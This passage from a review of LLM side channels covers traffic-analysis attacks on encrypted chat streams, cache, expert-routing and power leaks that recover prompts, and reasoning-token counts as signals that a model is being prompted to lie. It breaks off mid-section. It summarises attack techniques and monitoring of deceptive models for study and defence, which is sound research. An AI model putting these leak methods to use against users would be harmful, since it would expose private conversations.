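McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to this ratio of 10,000 to 1. For 17 models, the projected precision was 100% when the detector was set to catch 20% of target conversations. For eight of those models, it was still 100% when the detector was set to catch 50%. In its announcement, Microsoft described this as "no false alarms" but noted that the figures were projections limited by the amount of test data.

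The test was too small to support that description. The paper doesn't say how many background conversations the test included, but its projections are consistent with about 2,343, a fifth of the total. For several models, precision drops from 100% at 20% recall to 10.5% at 50% recall. A single false alarm would explain the drop. One in 2,343 is about 4.3 false alarms per 10,000 conversations, against 0.5 correct detections, which gives a precision of 0.5 / (0.5 + 4.3), or about 10.5%.

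On this reading, "100%" means that the detector raised no false alarms in about 2,343 attempts. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 0.1% would get this result about one time in ten. At 20% recall, 98% of its alerts in the 10,000-to-1 scenario would be false. It's unlikely that all 17 results were due to such luck, so many of the true rates are probably below 0.1%. But the test can't show whether a given detector's alerts would be nearly always right or usually wrong in that scenario.

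### What the defences achieved

McDonald and Bar Or tested random padding, batching (sending several tokens together) and packet injection (mixing in fake messages). They tested padding on new traffic from a protected service, but tested the other two by modifying traffic they had already recorded.

| Defence | Service | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | GPT-4o mini on Azure | 97.5% | 92.9% |
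| Batches of five tokens | GPT-4o mini from OpenAI | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Injected packets | GPT-4o mini from OpenAI | 98.1% | 93.3% |

GPT-4o mini was a hard case, which is why the researchers chose it for their summary. Batches of five or more removed most of the risk for most of the other models they tried. Packet injection lowered the score for xAI's Grok 3 mini from 90% to 72% when the detector used only sizes. It doesn't delay the real tokens, but it typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

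The padding result is difficult to interpret. In the main experiment, the same type of classifier scored 91.3% on the same Azure model without padding. Scores on the two recordings of the unprotected service therefore differed by about 6 points, more than the 4.6 points that padding seemed to remove. The recordings may have differed in date or size, but either way a single comparison is weak evidence of padding's effect.

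Microsoft nevertheless concluded that its padding had made the attack no longer a practical risk. That may well be right, because an attack can score in the low nineties and still produce many false alarms. In the main experiment, the best score for this model was 93.4%, but the projected precision was only 2.3% at 10% recall. By that standard, though, the service was hardly at practical risk before the padding either.

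### How providers responded

The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI made changes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI's streamed responses now include a field called "obfuscation" with random text of varying length. Azure copied the idea, and Mistral added a similar field called "p". Some other providers declined to make changes and several never replied, but McDonald and Bar Or didn't name them. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported no sign that anyone had used the attack outside research.

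The scores in the 28-model comparison all predate these fixes, so they describe how the services behaved in 2025. Many of the models are also old now. Nobody seems to have published results from repeating the comparison on the protected services, so the main evidence that the new padding works is Microsoft's check of Azure. OpenAI's change closes the gap that *NetEcho* described in OpenAI's API, at least for applications that pass the padding on to their users.

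### The 2026 benchmark

The largest set of recordings so far comes from Pouryousef and colleagues, who published it in September 2026 so that researchers could compare attacks and defences on the same data. It contains 60,000 conversations with single models, and runs in which several AI agents worked on a task together. An agent here is a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out a task, often with tools. The paper's summary gives higher figures than its detailed results:

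| What the observer guesses | Chance | Summary | Detailed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 10 models is answering | 10% | 97.7% | 95.7% |
| Which of 6 kinds of prompt the user sent | 16.7% | 76.7% | 67.4% |
| Which of 10 kinds of task the agents are doing | 10% | up to 90.7% | 85.3–86.0% |

The paper doesn't explain the differences. The number of agent runs also differs, from 2,838 in the summary to 3,970 in the description of the method. The detailed results are safer to use because the paper explains how the researchers obtained them.

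The 60,000 conversations contain only 60 different prompts, each sent 100 times to each of ten models. The models were all open, had about 3 to 15 billion parameters, and ran on the researchers' own server. That server sent each piece of text in a separate message, without the padding that some commercial services now use. The observer had a complete list of the possible models and prompts, and knew where each conversation began and ended. A real observer would encounter models and prompts that weren't on the list, and this classifier would have to label them as ones that were.

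In a separate test, adding instructions before and after each prompt reduced the accuracy of model identification from 93.2% to 69.5%. Changing the temperature setting reduced it to between 75% and 89%. Accuracy was still 92.2% when the number of candidate models was doubled to 20.

Pouryousef and colleagues found that their detector could identify the kind of prompt with 51.7% accuracy from the length of the request alone, because some kinds of prompt were much longer than others. They therefore used only the replies, which gave the 67.4% accuracy in the table. The detector most often confused programming with mathematics. Replies to both tend to proceed in steps, and their timing was similar.

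### Computation, wording and packaging

The timing and size of encrypted messages depend on how fast the model computes, which words it writes, and how the server packs those words into messages. Only the model's speed is direct evidence of its processing, and it accounts for less of these results than one might infer from their accuracy.

In the 2026 benchmark, the typical gap between packets ranged from about 19 ms to 52 ms depending on the model. Models of different sizes can be expected to differ in this way. Timing alone identified the right model 66.5% of the time, compared with 94.2% for features of "bursts" (runs of packets traveling in the same direction).

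Pouryousef and colleagues also estimated the leak in bits. Naming one of ten equally likely models takes log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. The sizes of the bursts in the replies supplied about 3.02 bits, and the gaps between packets about 1.68. (The two overlap, so they can't be added.)

Much of the burst signal probably has little to do with either computation or wording. For any one model, the smallest burst in a reply was almost always the same size, whatever the prompt, and there were eight different sizes across the ten models. Wording varies from one reply to the next, so it can't easily produce a constant size. The researchers suggest that the server's own data about the reply could be responsible, though they didn't identify the cause. The length of the model's name in each message, for example, would have this effect.

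Two of the ten models shared a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 design, but one had extra training in science. The detector recognised them 100% and 96.7% of the time. Their computation per token should be nearly identical, so the detector must have told them apart mostly by the text they produced or how the server labelled it.

The *Whisper Leak* results allow a cleaner comparison, because OpenAI and Azure offered some of the same models:

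| Model | Score when OpenAI served it | Score when Azure served it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 98.6% | 93.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 98.0% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 97.1% | 91.0% |

The model was nominally the same in each row, so the gap presumably reflects how the two companies served it. The way tokens were grouped into packets also determined which signal was most useful. Mistral Large arrived one token at a time, and sizes alone gave a perfect score, while timing alone gave at most 64%. Gemini 2.5 Pro arrived in chunks of about 18 tokens, which obscured the word lengths, and timing scored 83% to size's 79%. If a service uses speculative decoding, the number of accepted draft tokens in each packet adds another signal from the computation.

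A provider can therefore remove much of the leak by changing its packaging, without touching the model.

### Agents leave larger traces

Agents produce more distinctive traffic than chatbots because they do more than write text. An agent that searches the web produces one burst of traffic for the search and another for the summary. An agent that generates an image writes a short description, pauses, and then sends a large file. Hiding the length of individual words does little to disguise these larger patterns.

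Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, tested this on 50 custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users have set up for particular jobs. Their system, AgentPrint, distinguished five kinds of activity with 94.1% accuracy. It identified the agent 86.7% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. The F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 0.924 for activities and 0.866 for agents. When the test included agents that were not in the training data, the median F1 score for identifying agents stayed above 0.80.

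The researchers tested AgentPrint on a real commercial website, unlike the 2026 benchmark. AgentPrint worked even though ChatGPT's site was probably already padding its text, since Zhang, Wu and colleagues found padding there the same year. The test's main weakness is that the researchers designed the prompts to make each agent use its special functions. A real user might ask an email-writing agent a casual question about health and get ordinary chatbot traffic. The researchers also assumed that a person uses one agent at a time. The 50 agents they tested are a tiny sample of the more than 755,000 custom GPTs that existed in October 2024, so the problem of rare targets applies here too.

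Zhang, Deng and colleagues then tried to infer people's occupations from the agents they used. The system chose three of 12 occupational groups and was counted as correct if the right one was among them, so chance accuracy was 25%. For simulated users in jobs well suited to language models, it was right 73.9% of the time. Including all jobs lowered this to 58.9%. Accuracy was 69.1% in a study of 49 real people, but that figure is based on which agents the participants preferred to use. It is stronger evidence that agents and occupations are linked than that an eavesdropper could follow someone for weeks and work out their job.

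The agent tests in the 2026 benchmark show that such patterns can fail to carry over when a team is organised differently. Teams of two to five agents worked on tasks such as writing code, analysing contracts and answering medical questions. An observer who saw only one agent's traffic identified the kind of task 66.5% or 78% of the time, depending on how the team was organised. A detector trained on teams with a central planner did much worse on teams whose members all talked to each other, and vice versa, with accuracy falling from 83% to 52%. All the agents used the same small model, and the researchers recorded the traffic inside one machine rather than over a real network.

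### Surveillance outside the laboratory

These studies start with a clean recording of one conversation with a known service. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes how much less a company may see when it legitimately monitors its network for AI agents that staff use without approval. The company sees an encrypted connection, often to a delivery network that unrelated websites share. It can't tell which program opened the connection, and it misses models that run on staff laptops.

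The pattern of activity alone is also not enough to identify AI use. On one Windows computer, Canale and Soulis compared agents with ordinary programs that behaved the same way but connected to a service unrelated to AI. Two simple rules based on behaviour wrongly flagged every one of the ordinary programs. The rules used processes and connections on the computer, not packet sizes, so the comparison with traffic analysis is loose. Still, the result suggests that an observer needs to know which service a person is using before traffic analysis becomes very useful. A large chat service is often easy to identify. Zhang, Deng and colleagues found that ChatGPT's website used a limited set of internet addresses over several hours.

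McDonald and Bar Or call their results a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, because real attackers could collect more data and watch the same person repeatedly. More data did improve detection in their tests. But they also concede that noisy, mixed traffic could make detection harder, so "lower bound" is too strong. Repeated observation would help most if the errors were independent. A detector with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would then have a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly flagging both of two unrelated conversations. But one person's conversations tend to resemble each other, so a detector for money laundering could repeatedly flag a tax lawyer by mistake.

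False alarms are also less of an obstacle to a government than to a court. In the earlier example, the detector narrowed 10,001 conversations to eleven, ten of them from people who had done nothing of interest. A list that short can be investigated by other means, so the detector is useful to an authority willing to question ten innocent people. The risk is therefore most serious for people whose government controls the network and punishes certain topics, even if the detectors perform much worse than their published scores.

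Microsoft advises worried users to avoid sensitive topics on untrusted networks, use a VPN, choose providers that have added protection, and use services that don't stream their replies. A VPN hides the destination from someone on the same Wi-Fi, but it doesn't by itself change the pattern of packet sizes and delays, and the VPN company can see both the pattern and the destination. Turning off streaming removes the series of packets that most of these attacks rely on. The user then has to wait for the whole reply, and an observer can still see its total size and delay, so a short reply can still suggest a refusal.

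## Measurements on shared hardware and physical signals

A program on the same machine as the model, or a sensor near that machine, can pick up signals that never reach the network. These signals may show which parts of memory the model reads, which parts of the model are active, and how power draw or electromagnetic emission changes at each computing step.

Only some of these signals are timing channels, in which a delay shows how long the model worked or how busy the machine was. Most of the studies use memory access, which shows what data the model read. An observer often detects a read by timing its own use of memory, but it learns the location of the data rather than a duration. A few studies use physical emission (power draw or electromagnetic radiation).

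### Looking up tokens

A language model represents each token as a number, which it uses to look up a row of values in its embedding table. The table has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each row has its own place in memory, so an observer who sees which row the model reads can identify the token. During decoding, the model looks up each token it has just generated, so the sequence of lookups reveals the reply.

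Other programs that share the processor's hardware cache can detect these reads. The hardware cache is a small, fast memory for recently used data, separate from the KV cache. One program's reads change what the hardware cache holds, which affects how quickly another program's reads finish.

*I Know What You Said* (Gao, Hu et al., 2025) recovered text this way from Llama, Falcon and Gemma models running on local machines. The attack program needed no special privileges and never interacted with the model. The recovered replies had an average edit distance of 5.2% from the originals, roughly the share of the text that would have to change to make them match. The average for prompts was 17.3%. Prompts are probably harder to recover because the model processes their tokens together during prefill, so the lookups give less information about word order. Average similarity in meaning was at least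 98% for both replies and prompts.

In *Spill The Beans*, Adiletta and Sunar (2025) recovered 80–90% of an API key, a secret code that lets a program use a service, from a single run, but at most 40% of ordinary English text. Their program missed more reads as it monitored more tokens, so it could track only part of the vocabulary. A key uses a small set of tokens, which made it easier to recover than ordinary English.

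These attacks work only if the lookup goes through the CPU. Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detokenization Leaks* that the leak disappears when the whole model fits in GPU memory, which is common for local models. They therefore targeted a later step, in which software on the CPU turns each token number back into text.

In a controlled test on a desktop computer, the attack recovered the meaning of a reply's first segment 61.6% of the time. On a live agent called OpenClaw, the figure fell to 30.1%. A language model judged which recoveries were successful, and its standard could be loose. It accepted one in which "fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome" had become "cyanobacteria and fungi". The attacker's program had to run on the same processor core as the victim's software and learn the memory patterns of that particular running copy beforehand.

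Running the model on the GPU doesn't prevent the lookup leak on Apple's M1 chip, where the CPU and GPU share a cache. *SLAC* (Xu, Roy and colleagues, 2026) recovered up to 94.8% of sensitive keywords in prompts and 88.9% of the tokens in replies. Both of these top figures come from a version of the attack that also used the GPU. With the CPU alone, the ranges were 76–81% for keywords and 71–85% for reply tokens. The keyword test was fairly easy, because each prompt contained exactly one entry from a known list of 1,000 diseases or 100 stock tickers.

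On the smaller vocabulary, the cache measurements identified only which of 128 groups a token belonged to, with more than 99% accuracy. Xu and colleagues covered the 3,000 most frequent tokens, about 23 per group, and used a copy of the model to pick the most likely token in the group. The method should therefore work better on predictable sentences than on surprising ones.

### Which experts the model uses

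In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. A component called the router scores all the experts for the token and selects the k with the highest scores. The layer then computes:

output = u + g₁e₁(u) + g₂e₂(u) + … + gₖeₖ(u)

Here u is the list of numbers representing the token as it enters the layer, eᵢ(u) is the output of the i-th selected expert, and gᵢ is the weight the router gives that output. The weights add up to 1. DeepSeek-V2 Lite, for example, has 64 experts in a layer and selects six per token, which saves most of the computation.

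Expert choices reveal more about internal processing than token lookups do, because they show the path a token takes through the network. In *MoEcho*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) first recorded these paths directly to check that they depended on the text. Prompts about the common cold and prompts about haemophilia produced significantly different activity in 353 of the model's 1,664 experts. Only 85 experts differed between liver cancer and colon cancer, which are closer in meaning.

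They then tried to observe the experts from another program on the same machine, using memory access, timing and the GPU's performance counters (built-in readings of how hard its parts are working). They could estimate only how many prompt tokens each expert received during prefill, but could identify the experts for each token during decode. On DeepSeek-V2 Lite, which has about 16 billion parameters, they inferred patients' private details with 99.8% accuracy. They also recovered 92.8% of reply tokens when the model ran on a CPU and 82.5% on a GPU.

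The 99.8% applies to short medical forms with fixed wording. When the patient's details appeared in free text, even with a perfect record of the prefill activity, the attack identified the illness only 57% of the time for short texts and 69% for longer ones. That is still a serious leak, since guessing among the 116 possible illnesses would succeed less than 1% of the time. For a small model with only four experts per layer, the rate was 8–10%.

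The experts were also harder to identify when three other programs were running the same model. Accuracy fell from 99.2% to 81.4% on the CPU and from 94.3% to 68.3% on the GPU.

*Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Nuriyev and Kulp, 2026) tested how much text a complete record of expert choices would reveal. The test used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which selects four of 32 experts in each of 24 layers. There are 35,960 ways to choose four experts from 32, so one layer's choice can carry at most log₂ 35,960 ≈ 15.1 bits. Over 24 layers, the limit is about 363 bits per token, far more than the 17.6 bits needed to identify one of the model's 201,088 tokens.

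The actual amount of information is much lower than 363 bits, because some combinations occur more often than others and the choices in different layers are related. Accounting for the uneven frequency of combinations alone lowers the limit to 206 bits. Even so, a decoder that used one token's experts at a time identified the correct token 63.1% of the time. Accuracy rose to 91.2% when the decoder processed the experts for 32 tokens together and could use the context.

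This result shows how damaging a leak of expert choices would be, but not how easily one could happen, because Nuriyev and Kulp already had the record and took no hardware measurements. They used all 24 layers and did not test how much text a partial record would reveal. When they added random errors to the record, accuracy fell but the decoder still recovered some text.

Both studies used the path to recover words or personal details. Neither tested whether the path could show why a model chose its answer. That test would require matching paths to known differences in the model's reasoning.

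### Skipped neurons and protected virtual machines

Some serving programs save work at a much finer level. For any given token, many of a model's neurons (its basic computing units) output zero, so the software can skip the weights that would multiply those zeros. In the models that Jo, Park and colleagues (2026) profiled for *SparSEEty*, the average neuron was active for 1.5% to 26% of tokens, depending on the model. The weights the software reads therefore depend on the text.

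Jo and colleagues ran such a model in a virtual machine, a software-defined computer that a customer can rent from a cloud company. They protected it with Intel's TDX, which encrypts the virtual machine's memory so that the host, the company running the physical machine, can't read it. But the host still manages the memory and can learn which areas the virtual machine uses.

Jo and colleagues reconstructed prompts and replies with BLEU scores above 0.95 by observing 100 neurons in the model's first layer. BLEU measures how many word sequences two texts share, and 1 is a perfect match. The observation slowed the model by only 3.7–7.2%. The attack requires a malicious host that knows the underlying model, and a service that runs on CPUs and skips inactive neurons. A program that reads all the weights for every token wouldn't have this leak.

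Because the first layer is closest to the input, its neurons may reveal which token the model received without revealing much about what the rest of the network does with it. So although the signal comes from inside the model, this experiment is better evidence about privacy than about reasoning.

In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues attacked the same kind of protected machine without relying on skipped neurons. They observed memory access while the software split the prompt into tokens, a step that usually runs on the CPU even when the model runs on a GPU. From a single run, they recovered prompts with an average similarity to the originals of 91.5% for Llama 3.2 and 94.2% for Gemma 3.

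Intel excludes this type of side channel from the threats that TDX is meant to stop. This matters because customers choose a protected machine when they don't want to trust the host with their text. Cai and colleagues favoured trusted hardware for proving which model a provider runs, but such proof doesn't by itself keep the prompt secret.

*When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of protected computing for AI agents, notes that researchers have not systematically studied leaks from attention, the KV cache or speculative decoding in these environments, so there may be more leaks to find.

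### Power, emissions and partitioned GPUs

A processor's power draw and electromagnetic field change with the calculations it performs. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues, 2026) measured the field around a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer, while it ran a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The recording showed the embedding lookup, each of the model's 16 layers, and the final step, in which the model scores every token in its vocabulary. The final step leaked the most useful information about which token the model would write.

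A detector trained on 50 words, mostly about health, recognised them with 97.2% accuracy. It did much worse on new words. Even the best version for unseen words ranked the right token in the top 100 of 128,256 candidates only 67% of the time, and almost never in the top five. The researchers also fixed the processor's speed and used an electronic signal to mark the start of the final step, and an attacker could not count on either.

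They report recovering the keyword in a user's prompt 88.7% of the time. But those prompts asked the model to say the keyword, so recovering the prompt's keyword was much the same task as recovering a keyword from the reply.

Power draw can also leak information in a data centre, without a physical probe. NVIDIA's A100 GPU can be divided into partitions for different customers, but in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) read the power draw of the whole GPU from an ordinary account. They tested a model with a recurrent state, which is a fixed-size summary of earlier text. A person's private history changed this summary, which changed the model's choice of experts for later, public text. The difference in work changed the timing of the power signal.

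From this they estimated the ages of 60 synthetic authors with an average error of 7.8 years, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the median age. Each author required 320 seconds of scheduled measurement and many repeated requests. The leak was weak and revealed only one rough attribute, but it occurred while the model was processing text that contained nothing private.

NVIDIA's GH200 combines a CPU and a GPU and automatically moves frequently used data between their memories. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) used delays in these moves to identify which model a customer on another GPU partition was running, with about 90% accuracy. It also estimated prompt length with an average error of 4.6 tokens, but did not recover any text. As in the cross-GPU refusal study, customers could affect each other's timing without sharing any data.

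NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but doesn't consider them a security issue, because the leak is coarse and customers who don't trust each other don't share the fast link between processors. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that their attack doesn't require customers to share that link.

### How the studies compare

| Study | Signal | Model and hardware | Access needed | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
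| Gao and colleagues | Memory access and timing | Llama, Falcon and Gemma models on local machines | Ordinary program on the machine | Edit distance of 5.2% for replies and 17.3% for prompts |
| Adiletta and Sunar | Memory access | Model whose embedding table is visible to the CPU | Program on the same CPU | 80–90% of an API key; up to 40% of English text |
| Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues | Memory access | Phi-3-mini on a live local agent | Program on the same processor core | 30.1% of first segments |
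| Xu and colleagues | Memory access | Models with 0.35 and 1.1 billion parameters on an Apple M1 | Ordinary program on the machine | Up to 94.8% of keywords and 88.9% of reply tokens |
| Ding and colleagues | Memory access, timing and GPU counters | DeepSeek-V2 Lite (16 billion) on one CPU or GPU | Program on the same CPU core, or on the same GPU with access to its counters | 92.8% of reply tokens on the CPU; 82.5% on the GPU |
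| Nuriyev and Kulp | None measured | gpt-oss-20b | Complete record of expert choices | 91.2% of tokens |
| Jo and colleagues | Memory access | Models that skip neurons, on a CPU with TDX | Control of the host | BLEU above 0.95 |
| Hornetz and colleagues | Memory access | Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 with TDX | Control of the host | 91.5% and 94.2% similarity for prompts |
| Nazaraliyev and colleagues | Timing | Several models on a GH200 | Another partition of the same GPU | About 90% accuracy in identifying the model; no text |
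| Alhalawani and colleagues | Physical emission | Llama 3.2 (1 billion) on a Raspberry Pi 5 | Sensor beside the processor | 97.2% accuracy on 50 known words |
| Fu and colleagues | Physical emission (power) | Model with a recurrent state on an A100 | Account that can read the GPU's power draw, and repeated requests | Age with an average error of 7.8 years |

The results in the last column come from different measures, so readers can't use them to rank the attacks. For instance, a similarity of 91.5% doesn't mean 91.5% of the words were right.

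### Large shared services

Most of these attacks would be much harder against a large chat service, because its users can send text to the servers but normally can't run their own programs there. A cloud customer who rents part of a machine might be able to, but would still have to be assigned the same machine as the model.

Batching would also obscure the expert signal. Suppose each token uses six of 64 experts, chosen at random. A batch of 32 tokens from different customers would use about 61 of the 64 on average, so knowing which experts were active would reveal very little about any one customer. In practice, experts aren't chosen at random and some receive more tokens than others, so batching wouldn't necessarily remove the signal.

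The effect of model size is harder to predict. The experiments on real hardware mostly used small models on a single device, whereas a large service may spread one model over many GPUs. Ding and colleagues expect this to reduce some leaks but suggest that traffic between the devices could create new ones, a possibility they haven't tested. A larger vocabulary makes tokens harder to tell apart. On the same laptop, the attack on the step that turns tokens back into text recovered 57.5% of first segments from a model with a 32,000-token vocabulary and 39.7% from one with 128,000 tokens.

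The attacks on protected virtual machines probably carry over best to commercial services, because the host already controls the hardware and a customer with a dedicated virtual machine has no other users' requests to obscure their own. A larger model wouldn't necessarily weaken Hornetz and colleagues' attack, since the prompt leaks before the model starts to process it. Their test machines were small and ran at fixed speeds, however, so accuracy could be lower on a busy commercial service.

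### Defences

A program can avoid leaking text through memory access if its pattern of reads doesn't depend on the text. Hornetz and colleagues built a tokenizer that works this way and found the slowdown acceptable. Balancing the work across experts or adding dummy computation could similarly hide which experts a model chooses, but Nuriyev and Kulp haven't measured how much this would reduce speed or quality. They also advise operators to protect records of expert choices as carefully as the text itself, including in logs and when data moves between machines.

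Keeping untrusted programs off the same processor core blocks some attacks on local models. The simplest way to do this is to turn off the feature that lets two programs share a core, but Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues cite a performance loss of 25–35%. Restarting the model or rearranging its tables forces an attacker to relearn the memory patterns, which delays the attack but doesn't remove the leak.

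Operators can also restrict who may read performance counters and power data. Fu and colleagues report that, after an earlier study, NVIDIA recommended turning off these readings on partitioned GPUs and in confidential deployments. The operator could still keep the data for itself, for instance to verify how much computing its customers do.

For small devices in public places, Alhalawani and colleagues suggest shielding the processor and varying the order of its calculations, but they have not tested either measure. A locked enclosure would at least make it harder to get a sensor close enough.

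## Reasoning-token counts as a sign of effort or untruthfulness

The hardware studies mostly tried to recover text. Someone overseeing a model may want to know other things, such as whether a question was hard for the model or whether its answer is honest. Reading the model's reasoning would normally be the best way to find out, but the text isn't always available. OpenAI, for example, gives customers the number of reasoning tokens but not the reasoning itself. Reasoning text can also be unreadable, or unfaithful, meaning that it leaves out something that influenced the answer. Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026) expect these problems to grow, so in *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* they tested whether the token count alone differs between truthful and untruthful answers.

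When a provider doesn't report a reasoning-token count, response time can substitute for it. Morales and colleagues found a rank correlation between the two of at least 0.97 for the two models they ran on their own machine and 0.78 for one they accessed over the internet.

### The comparison with human response times

Psychologists use response time as a rough measure of mental effort. People take longer over harder choices, and on average they take longer to lie than to tell the truth. A common explanation is that a liar has to recall the truth, suppress it and come up with something else.

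Response time is an imperfect measure even for people. Davidson (2026) points out in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* that it combines reading, attention, deliberation and the movement needed to respond. A token count has different flaws. It leaves out the work done during prefill and counts repetition the same as progress.

Researchers usually compare the time people take on a problem with the number of tokens a model generates. They count tokens because a model's running time depends more on the hardware than on the problem, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*.

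### Harder problems take more tokens

In the best-known comparison, *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) gave people and reasoning models the same seven kinds of problem. Arithmetic took the least effort for both, and puzzles that require working out how one coloured grid turns into another took the most.

*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) gives the main correlations between human response times and DeepSeek-R1's token counts. The correlation averaged 0.57 among problems of the same kind and 0.97 across the seven kinds. A correlation of 0.57 means one measure accounts for about a third of the variation in the other (0.57² ≈ 0.32). The 0.97 is based on only seven averages, so it is a poor guide to any single problem.

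Such correlations may arise because long questions take people longer to read and also lead models to write more. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) controlled for this in a study of abductive reasoning, which means finding the best explanation for incomplete evidence. Each of 120 people saw the beginning and end of 40 short stories, from a set of 160, and chose which of two events better explained what happened in between.

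The length of the question alone had a correlation of 0.67 with human response time. Arthur therefore used partial correlations, which remove the part of each measure that length can predict:

partial r = (r_TH − r_TL × r_HL) / √((1 − r_TL²)(1 − r_HL²))

Here T, H and L are the logarithms of the token count, the human response time and the question length. If T and H each had a correlation of 0.67 with L and were related only through L, their correlation with each other would be about 0.45. The formula would reduce that 0.45 to zero.

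With this control, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 across seven reasoning models. The best model, GPT-OSS-120B, accounted for about 30% of the remaining variation in human response times. Because human times are noisy, no predictor could explain all of that variation, and Arthur estimated that the model accounted for 35% of what could be explained. DeepSeek-V3, which isn't trained as a reasoning model, reached 0.20 when told to think step by step. That was not significantly lower than DeepSeek-R1's 0.33, so the link may not be specific to reasoning models.

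A count from a single run is also noisy. When Arthur averaged the counts from 25 runs per question, with GPT-OSS-20B's wording allowed to vary, the correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55. An overseer watching a model in ordinary use would normally have only one run.

### Weak for one decision, strong for a group

Davidson's study, which used a task with no correct answer, shows how much averaging matters. Each of 1,854 people saw 15 pairs of invented social media posts and chose the post in each pair that was more likely to break a hate speech policy. Six reasoning models judged the same pairs. Davidson controlled the difficulty by changing the slurs in the posts, since a pair is easy to judge when only one post contains a serious slur.

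When both posts used the same slur or neither contained one, people took about 31% longer than on other pairs, and the models wrote 51% to 306% more reasoning tokens. This is better evidence than a plain correlation, because Davidson set the difficulty in advance instead of inferring it from the responses.

For single decisions, however, the correlation between human time and token count was only 0.15 to 0.19, or 2–4% of the variation. Each pair had only one human judge, so one distracted person could distort the comparison. When Davidson averaged the results for each of the 28 combinations of slurs, the correlation rose to 0.85–0.93. Averaging over random groups of the same size didn't produce this increase, so it reflects real differences between kinds of decision.

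A moderation team could use reasoning-token counts to find kinds of cases that need human review. When choosing between two posts, the models agreed with the human judge 75–95% of the time on the fifth of pairs where they reasoned least, and 51–63% of the time on the fifth where they reasoned most. Agreement of 51% is close to chance. A high count may therefore mark a decision on which people would disagree with the model, though it can't show who is right.

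### What the correlations can't show

Two systems can both spend more effort on the same problems without solving them in the same way. De Varda and colleagues accept this and defend only the claim that the systems distribute effort similarly across problems. Their critics question whether token counts measure effort at all.

Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, varied how much GPT-OSS-120B reasoned, and in one condition removed the reasoning entirely. Accuracy barely changed on five of the six tasks. They suggest that models learn from examples in which harder problems have longer solutions, then reproduce that pattern whether or not the extra tokens help. Davidson replies that many models also learn by being rewarded for correct answers, and that learned imitation is a less likely explanation on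 an unfamiliar task with no correct answer. Either way, the token count could still be a useful sign of difficulty, but it wouldn't show that the model needed the extra tokens.

Hu and Wang tested whether the match with people depends on whether the user sets reasoning effort to low, medium or high. They ran two GPT-OSS models on six kinds of problem. The correlation across kinds was 0.89 at all three settings, and the correlations within each kind hardly changed. They concluded that training fixes how a model distributes its effort, while the setting only caps that effort.

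The evidence for this is weak. The setting barely changed the average number of tokens on arithmetic and changed it only modestly on the other tasks, so any effect of length on the correlation would have been hard to see. Hu and Wang had said beforehand that a stable correlation would be uninformative if the setting did not change the length. Their statistical tests were also inconclusive.

They have a better argument against the idea that the models pad every answer equally. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the harder kind of arithmetic problem took more tokens than the easier one. But this tally doesn't measure the size of the difference, and Vankov and colleagues found similar token counts for one-digit and two-digit sums.

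The effort setting can matter far more on other models. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* estimates that, in one test, GPT-5's reasoning cost nearly 30 times as much at low effort as at minimal effort, and over 100 times as much at medium. An overseer who didn't know the setting could easily mistake a change in it for a change in the model's behaviour.

### Long reasoning and wrong answers

Correlations across problems also don't show how successful and failed attempts at the same problem differ. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) reanalysed de Varda and colleagues' data to compare them. Models tended to write more on the coloured-grid puzzles that took people longer. But among attempts at the same puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, while the models' failed attempts tended to be longer than their successful ones.

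People seem to give up on some puzzles early, whereas models keep writing. Each model tried each puzzle only once, which limits the comparison to different models on the same puzzle rather than one model's good and bad attempts. The pattern was also less clear on a relational reasoning task, where each model made only five to eight errors.

*Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models* reports that OpenAI's o3 took a median of 2.0 s when it answered a surgery question correctly and 2.5 s when it was wrong, though the two ranges overlapped heavily. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanovic et al., 2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 tends to return to ideas it has already explored and that extra reasoning can make its performance worse. A high reasoning-token count can therefore accompany a wrong answer even when the model is not being dishonest.

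### Truth, lies and indifference

Morales and colleagues published a study of untruthfulness in October 2026, for which they wrote 210 four-option multiple-choice questions. Some asked the model to apply a rule, others asked about facts or common opinion, and the rest asked what a person should do. The questions covered both moral and non-moral subjects.

Each model answered every question in three assigned roles, as a truth-teller, a liar, and someone who speaks without regard for whether a statement is true. Morales and colleagues call the third role a "bullshitter", following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. The visible answer was always a single letter, so any real difference in length had to come from the reasoning.

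They tested two small models on their own machine, Gemma-4-e4b and Qwen-3.5-9b, and the larger GPT-OSS-120B through a hosting company. Each model went through the full set of questions many times, which left between 6,930 and 12,600 responses per model. The truthful instruction produced the shortest reasoning in all three:

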